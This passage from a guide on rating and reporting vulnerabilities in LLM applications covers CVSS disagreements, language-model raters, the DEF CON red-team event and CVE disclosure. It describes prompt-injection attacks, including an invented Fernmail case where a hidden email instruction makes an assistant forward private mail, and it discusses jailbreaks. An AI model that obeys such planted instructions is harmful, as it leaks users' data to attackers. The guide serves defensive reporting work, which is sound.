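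Pairs of raters chose the same band 92% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original rater's band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80. With only 25 threats, its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect.

These raters first worked through two practice examples, and the researchers told them which version of the system to assume. The scoring rules also said which kind of damage each attacker's goal causes, so an unauthorised payment always counted as a loss of integrity. The raters therefore didn't have to settle some questions that professionals usually disagree on, which makes the study better evidence for detailed rules than for AIVSS itself.

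The test also used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the agent factors. A one-point disagreement on CVSS therefore changed the result by only about half a point. The study doesn't report how often people agreed on individual metrics. OWASP has since changed the formula. One threat in the study had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, which gave 7.2 (high) under version 0.5. The same ratings give 9.4 (critical) under version 0.8.

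No one seems to have published a test yet of how closely raters agree when they use Anthropic's CJS. Such a test should start with the capability-gain axis, because the whole rating can depend on it.

### Language models as raters

Companies that receive more reports than they can read may want a language model to suggest the severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Each report had a CVSS vector that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. With the best prompt, a model chose the right severity band for just under 50% of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39%.

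The models' errors were mostly overestimates. With every model and prompt the researchers used, at least 45% of the scores were too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The researchers' explanation is that a high score needs only one plausible attack, while a low score needs evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports seldom contain. This is a more serious problem than the professionals' changes of mind, which raised ratings about as often as they lowered them, because a list sorted by a model would put too many findings at the top.

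The eight models are now old, and GPT-4o was among the best of them. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, one of which showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. The model scored this flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could use it to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. The score fell to 4.2 when another copy of the model first separated what the reporter had demonstrated from what the reporter had claimed.

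The "right" answers are debatable too. Huntr's published score for the email flaw is 8.1 (high), and NVD's is 3.5 (low). Their scores differ on three of the four reports. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible, and the 50% figure doesn't show how many.

### Why raters disagree

The CV injection shows how much depends on two questions. Under CVSS 3.1, most of the ratings are easy. One possible vector starts with CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N, for a simple attack over the network without an account. It continues with /UI:R/S:U, which means that the attack needs user interaction and leaves Scope unchanged, and ends with /C:H/I:N/A:N, because only confidentiality suffers.

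The finding scores 6.5 (medium). If a rater changes UI:R to UI:N because the recruiter only asked an ordinary question, the score rises to 7.5 (high). The table also includes the second question, whether the mailbox is part of the tool.

| | Mailbox is part of the tool (Scope Unchanged) | Mailbox is separate (Scope Changed) |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's question counts as interaction | 6.5, medium | 7.4, high |
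| It doesn't count | 7.5, high | 8.6, high |

All four scores describe the same theft, and a careful tester could defend any of them. Scope alone can move a finding into the critical band. Mansour Bahar and Wazan list two prompt injections, scored 8.2 (high) and 9.3 (critical), whose vectors differ only in Scope. Scope was also one of the two metrics that differed between EchoLeak's two scores.

Version 4.0's Passive rating should reduce disagreement about user interaction, but scorers still have to decide which system was damaged. The CV injection scores 7.1 if the mailbox belongs to the tool. If a tester decides that the loss falls entirely on the company's mail server, a separate system, it scores about 6.3, which is medium. Under version 3.1, treating the mailbox as separate raised the score, so a habit learned on the old version can have the opposite effect on the new one.

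The third question is whether to measure the damage at the model or at the systems it connects to. A rater who looks only at the model sees that the attacker changed its behaviour, which might count as a low loss of integrity. With no user interaction, that scores 5.3 under CVSS 3.1. A rater who instead counts the data taken from the mailbox scores the same attack 7.5.

Jailbreaks are even harder to rate consistently, because often no connected system has lost anything. In the study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, the three models' combined CVSS ratings for the jailbreak method PAIR were low for damage to confidentiality and high for damage to integrity. On OWASP's scale from 0 to 9, the same models gave PAIR 8 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity. The raters seem to have had no clear basis for judging what the attack damages.

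Reports can also confuse raters by mixing what happened with what might happen. In one report that Feng, Li and Zhang studied, a flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned that this might lead to further attacks. The agreed rating for confidentiality was None because the flaw disclosed no data, but every usable model rating was High.

### What would help

Written decision rules have the best evidence behind them. Raters with the most detailed rules agreed the most, and professionals who consulted CVSS documents scored better. But rules help only if people can find them. FIRST had already settled the question about stored cross-site scripting, yet 42% of participants chose the other answer. Its advice on malicious documents was spread over several texts that were hard to reconcile.

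A team that tests LLM applications could put its scoring rules on one page. One rule might count a normal question to an assistant as Passive interaction under CVSS 4.0. Another might treat a mailbox used only by the tool as part of the tool, and a shared mail server as a separate system. Under a third, testers could score what an attacker can do after the demonstrated step and list any further consequences separately. Such rules won't always produce the best rating, but two testers who follow them will give the same one.

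Some evidence suggests that an organisation can become consistent in this way. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the CVSS 3.1 scores that organisations publish for flaws with identical descriptions. It found that Oracle, which has many such flaws, rarely contradicted itself, though this doesn't show that its scores are right.

Worked examples help people apply the rules, but readers may copy any mistakes in them, such as the wrong User Interaction rating in the AIVSS example. Examples help language models less reliably. Adding one to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four percentage points, and small models sometimes scored the example instead of the report.

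A second rater catches slips, but voting is a poor way to settle a real disagreement. If 60% of scorers favour one value, two independent scorers will disagree 48% of the time, and a majority of three will pick the more popular value only 65% of the time. The popular value may also be wrong. For the two cross-site scripting flaws, most professionals chose Scope Unchanged, although FIRST's examples point to Changed. The second rater is more useful if both people fill in the vector separately, compare it metric by metric, and look up the rule wherever they differ. A CVSS assessment takes about five minutes, so this is practical for any finding that might be high or critical.

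Printing the CVSS vector beside the severity band takes almost no effort. It doesn't make people agree, but it shows them what they disagree about and lets them catch errors they couldn't notice from the band alone. Three of the eight CVSS scores that Mansour Bahar and Wazan list for one group of jailbreaks don't match their vectors. Two vectors that should score 5.8 (medium) appear as 7.2 (high), and one that should score 3.7 (low) appears as 5.4 (medium). Language models make similar mistakes, and Feng, Li and Zhang recommend having the model supply only the vector and calculating the score from it with the formula.

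They also suggest that raters mark a metric as undetermined when the report doesn't contain the answer. For the CV injection, a tester who isn't sure how to treat the recruiter's question could write "6.5, or 7.5 if asking a question doesn't count as interaction". The application's owner can then apply the company's rule instead of guessing which rule the tester used.

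## What does a complete report contain, and who receives it?

A complete report has everything a developer needs to repeat an attack, check how often it works, judge the harm and repair the cause. It usually goes first to the company that runs the application. A flaw in a product that many organisations use may also get a CVE number, but a way around a filter normally doesn't.

### The fields and the reason for each

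This list is a synthesis, not an official standard.

| Field | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Title that states the effect | The owner can see the harm at once. "Prompt injection" names only the cause. |
| System and model version | A provider can change the model while the application's version number stays the same. |
| Date and time | The owner can find the attempts in the logs and check for model updates since then. |
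| Starting state | Earlier messages, saved memory and files can change the result. |
| Steps, with the exact input attached | The owner can repeat the attack without asking the tester for help. |
| Success rule | Two people will count the same reply in the same way. |
| Full record of attempts | The reader can check that the tester didn't report only the best batch. |
| Count with its interval | The reader learns how often the attack works and how much of that could be luck. |
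| Evidence | A model can invent convincing output, so proof has to come from outside it. |
| Severity with its vector or criteria | A reader who disagrees with one rating can change it and see the result. |
| OWASP category with its edition | The developer can look for similar weaknesses under the right number. |
| Suggested fix | The tester has seen which step of the attack is easiest to block. |
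| Retest result | The owner learns whether the change stopped the attack. |

A report with thirteen fields can still be short. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Stig Palmquist of the software archive CPAN complained at a July forum that long AI-generated reports make real findings harder to assess. He wants the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a flaw. The forum was about flaws that AI tools discover in software, but his advice applies equally to flaws in LLM applications. A tester can keep the report to a page or two and attach the logs.

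### How published guidance compares

OWASP's AI Testing Guide helps more with choosing tests than with writing up the results. It has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate tests. According to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, the tester follows the same four stages in each test: defining an objective, running the test, interpreting the response and recommending a fix. These correspond to the success rule, steps, evidence and suggested fix in the list above. None of the guide's chapter titles mentions reporting, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project.

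OWASP's older guide for web applications, the *WSTG*, recommends writing reports for both executives and technical staff. It warns that its report format, which suits consultants, may be excessive for a bug bounty.

cph-sec's *Reporting and Communication*, a practitioners' handbook, is more useful for details specific to language models. It tells testers to record the system prompt, the temperature and the model's unedited output, and calls a finding that nobody can reproduce without them "effectively a hallucination of the red team process." Outside testers often can't see the system prompt or the temperature, in which case the report should say so and the owner can fill them in.

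### The DEF CON exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event at the DEF CON conference in August 2024 where hackers had to support their reports with data. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to block harmful requests and replies.

The organisers first wrote a model card, which describes a system's purpose and expected performance, and deliberately included claims that no model could meet. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope. Each report had to show that the problem was important, was supported by the data, and contradicted the model card. A panel that included OLMo's own safety staff judged the reports and paid for the good ones.

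The hackers submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The main awards were $50 and $500, so at most 14 reports could have earned $500.

The panel returned most reports at the first check, most commonly because the hacker had found only one example of a known kind of failure. Every language model fails sometimes, so one bad reply doesn't show that a model is worse than its documentation claims. On the first day the panel added the $50 award for interesting single prompts to keep people motivated. But participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of that day the panel had stopped paying for single examples of them. One security engineer, frustrated by the panel's early refusals and then by this change, later demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

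The software logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Participants had no way to label each reply as harmful or harmless, and McGregor and colleagues consider such labeling the most valuable feature to add. The automatic scoring tools confused people more than they helped.

The panel's standard of evidence suits general claims about a model. Showing that WildGuard misses a whole class of requests, for example, takes many different prompts. But a tester whose single email steals a mailbox in 7 of 10 attempts has already shown the harm, and other wordings are mainly useful for checking the fix.

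The rule about contradicting the documentation is worth copying for both kinds of finding, because it makes the tester quote the documented claim that the system contradicted. Sometimes the claim itself needs fixing. One policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The model card seemed to support that use, so the panel changed the card to rule it out.

### A complete finding

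The product and all the results in this example are invented. Fernmail is an email service with a built-in assistant that can search, read and send messages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An outsider can make the Fernmail assistant forward a user's private messages by sending one email |
| System and model | Fernmail Assistant 3.2 with its default settings. The interface gives the model version as 2026-08-20. The system prompt and temperature are unknown to the tester. |
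| Date | 5 October 2026, 10:00 to 13:00 UTC |
| Starting state | A test account with 20 ordinary messages and one private message containing a random marker. Before each attempt, the tester restored the mailbox, cleared the assistant's memory, opened a new session and changed the marker. |
| Steps | 1. From an outside address, send the account the attached email, which contains an instruction that the user can't see. 2. As the user, ask the assistant to summarise the unread mail. 3. Check the outside address for ten minutes. |
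| Success rule | The private message reaches the outside address with the correct marker within ten minutes. Fernmail's help page promises that the assistant sends mail only when the user asks. |
| Record of attempts | Attempts 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 succeeded. In attempt 3 the assistant ignored the instruction. In attempt 6 it warned the user. In attempt 9 it forwarded a newsletter instead of the private message. The log also contains six earlier trials in which the tester developed the wording. They are not part of the count. |
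| Count | 7 of 10 (95% interval: 40% to 89%). The same email without the hidden instruction: 0 of 10. |
| Evidence | Seven messages on the receiving server, each with the right marker, and screenshots of the account's sent folder |
| Severity | Critical under the criteria for data exfiltration: an outsider obtains confidential mail of their choice without a click. CVSS-B 4.0 score 7.1 (high). The vector is CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P for the attack, then /VC:H/VI:N/VA:N for damage to the assistant and /SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for damage to other systems. |
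| Category | Main: LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency. Also LLM01:2026 and LLM02:2026. CWE-1427. |
| Suggested fix | The program, not the model, should hold any email to an outside address until the user has seen the recipient and text and approved it. |
| Retest | 12 October 2026, version 3.2.1, same model version: 0 of 20 (0% to 16%). In 13 attempts the assistant still tried to forward the message, and the program held it. The tester approved none of them. |

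The two severity ratings differ because the user's ordinary question counts as interaction only under CVSS. Giving both is better than giving only the higher one, since the owner may sort findings by either.

The ten attempts without the hidden instruction are a control. If the assistant sometimes forwarded mail without the instruction, some of the seven successes might have nothing to do with the attack. If the instruction made no difference, all seven successes would fall by chance in the ten attempts that included it only about once in 650 tests.

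Attempt 9 is a failure under the rule, but the assistant still sent someone's mail to a stranger. The instruction therefore influenced the assistant's actions in eight attempts, not seven. A developer who saw only the count would miss this, so it helps to describe the failures as well as the successes.

The retest shows that the model is about as easy to mislead as before. The repair works because ordinary code now stops the message. A user who approves requests without reading them could still lose data, so the owner may also want to stop the assistant from sending mail while reading messages from strangers.

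### The same finding, badly reported

A careless tester might have written this about the same attack:

> Critical prompt injection (LLM02). Your mail assistant is vulnerable. I emailed it some hidden instructions and it leaked private messages. This works most of the time. Please improve your filters.

Fernmail's developers can't tell from this whether anyone lost anything. "Leaked" could mean the assistant showed a user their own mail, as intended, or invented a message that looked private. They don't know whether the victim had to click a link, so they can't check the critical rating.

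A report that an attack works "most of the time" could mean two successes in three attempts or 90 in 100. If the developers try the attack five times and it fails each time, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, their wording is different or the model has changed since. They also have no count to compare with a later test.

The category number is ambiguous too, because the report doesn't name the edition. The proposed repair would leave the assistant free to email strangers.

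### Where to send the report

The application's owner should normally get the report first. The owner controls the assistant's permissions, has the logs and can limit the damage without waiting for a better model.

The model's developer needs a copy of the report if the same attack works on the model alone or in several unrelated applications, or if it bypasses a restriction that the developer trained into the model. An outsider can't always tell which part is at fault. While judging the DEF CON reports, the panel found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of simply refusing. That made jailbreaks easier, although neither model had changed. A tester who isn't sure can send the report to the application's owner and ask them to forward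 it to the developer if needed.

A bounty programme is worth using if the finding fits its terms. The tester should check whether the programme accepts jailbreaks, whether it requires a minimum reproduction rate, and whether it restricts what researchers may publish.

The fourth possible recipient is a CVE numbering authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to issue CVE identifiers. Many authorities are software companies that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority responsible for the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier. A company that is an authority must let people request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict publication of the CVE record. If the only route is a bounty programme with such terms, the company loses its right to decide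 first.

If the company isn't a CVE Numbering Authority, MITRE prefers that the company request a CVE number from MITRE. The person who found the flaw can request one if the company refuses or doesn't answer.

### When an LLM flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CVE Numbering Authority should assign a CVE number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the product is within the authority's responsibilities. It can't refuse only because the product uses AI.

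The Fernmail finding would qualify. It closely resembles a real flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. GCVE lists that flaw as CVE-2024-3303 and describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a task or bug report. The record includes the affected versions and classifies the flaw as CWE-1427.

Several rules affect other LLM findings:

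- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method normally isn't a vulnerability. A reworded prompt that fools an injection classifier therefore gets no number unless the classifier is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its code.
- Insecure default settings should count as a vulnerability if they allow direct exploitation. An agent that runs commands without approval when first installed could qualify.
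- A product that was never available to the public shouldn't get a number. That rules out a recruitment tool that a company built only for its own staff.
- A flaw should get a number even if no fix exists.

The last rule contradicts a common explanation for why so few prompt injections have CVE numbers. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, argues that this is because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a separate defect that someone can patch. Its example is seven issues in ChatGPT that might have exposed personal data. This reasoning may explain what companies do, but the rules don't require a patch, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it repaired the flaw on its own servers.

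The authorities that assign CVE numbers have a lot of discretion. The CVE Program says they should disclose and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act on it. Customers of a hosted assistant often have nothing to install, so the second reason often doesn't apply and the company has to judge the potential harm itself. When an authority can't decide, it should assign the number.

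A tester can challenge a refusal to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and the responsible authority refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, another authority has to assign a number within a further 72 hours. If the flaw isn't public and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the tester has to use the dispute procedure. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a case in which one authority didn't consider a flaw a vulnerability and another published the record anyway.

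The programme has been working on clearer advice. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injections, should get CVE numbers. The drafting group said that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes this as a researcher's role, so it doesn't settle who should number a flaw in ChatGPT or Claude.

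CVE numbers aren't a reliable count of serious LLM incidents. OWASP publishes quarterly round-ups of major incidents, and the one for July to September 2026 gives CVE numbers only "where available". The round-ups also don't show what share of all LLM flaws have CVE numbers, because OWASP (2026) says the one for early 2026 isn't exhaustive, and the next covers only six selected cases.

### Flaws that several vendors share

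If three email services have assistants that forward private mail in response to a hidden instruction, the CVE Program bases the number of CVE identifiers on what the products have in common.

If all three use the same faulty package for sending mail, there is one vulnerability and one number. If the package's supplier is a numbering authority, it gets the first chance to assign that number. An email service that updates the package shouldn't get a second number for doing so.

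If the three services wrote their own code but use the same language model, the answer depends on whether there is a safe way to use the model. Each faulty product gets its own number if there is, and they share one if there isn't. Separate numbers make more sense here because an assistant that needs approval before it emails outsiders is a reasonably safe way to use the model, even if language models are "inherently confusable", as David C argues. Separate numbers are also the default when the authority isn't sure.

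The tester should tell all three companies at about the same time and agree with them on one publication date. If the first company to finish its repair publishes immediately, attackers learn what to try on the other two. Authorities that know about the same unpublished flaw should also work together on numbering it. Coordination takes more effort when a flaw affects a model's training, because the developer may not know every application that uses the model.

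### What to leave out of the public version

The private report should contain everything another person needs to repeat the attack, and OWASP recommends encrypting it so that only the recipient can read it. The public version needs much less detail. A CVE record must include at least one affected product and the type or cause of the weakness, and it should distinguish the flaw from similar ones, but it doesn't have to include a working attack.

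Once the new version of Fernmail is available, the tester could publish the title, affected versions, reproduction count, severity, category, fix and retest result. The exact email and the logs can stay private until most users have updated. Neither the public nor the private report should ever contain real people's messages or working passwords, which is another reason to use test accounts.

The CVE Program doesn't impose a disclosure policy, but many disclosure policies include an embargo, a period in which the tester says nothing publicly while the company prepares a fix. An embargo on a flaw with a CVE number can't last forever, because the numbering authority has to reject the number if the flaw is never disclosed.

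Withholding the wording of a prompt injection protects users less than withholding the code for a conventional exploit, because anyone who reads that Fernmail's assistant forwards mail without approval can write their own hidden instruction in an afternoon. The publication date therefore matters more than whether the report omits the wording, and publication should wait for the repair whenever possible.

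Jailbreaks are harder to disclose safely because the developer may never have a complete fix. McGregor and colleagues point out that disclosure helps users and the companies that build on a model, but also shows attackers how to exploit flaws that may still be open. They add that AI flaw reporting lacks the established disclosure culture that exists for security vulnerabilities. A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected models, the reproduction count and the kind of harm, and give the prompt only to the developers. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text but can't practically turn back into it. If someone later disputes the finding, the tester can show the prompt to a third party, who can confirm that it matches the hash.
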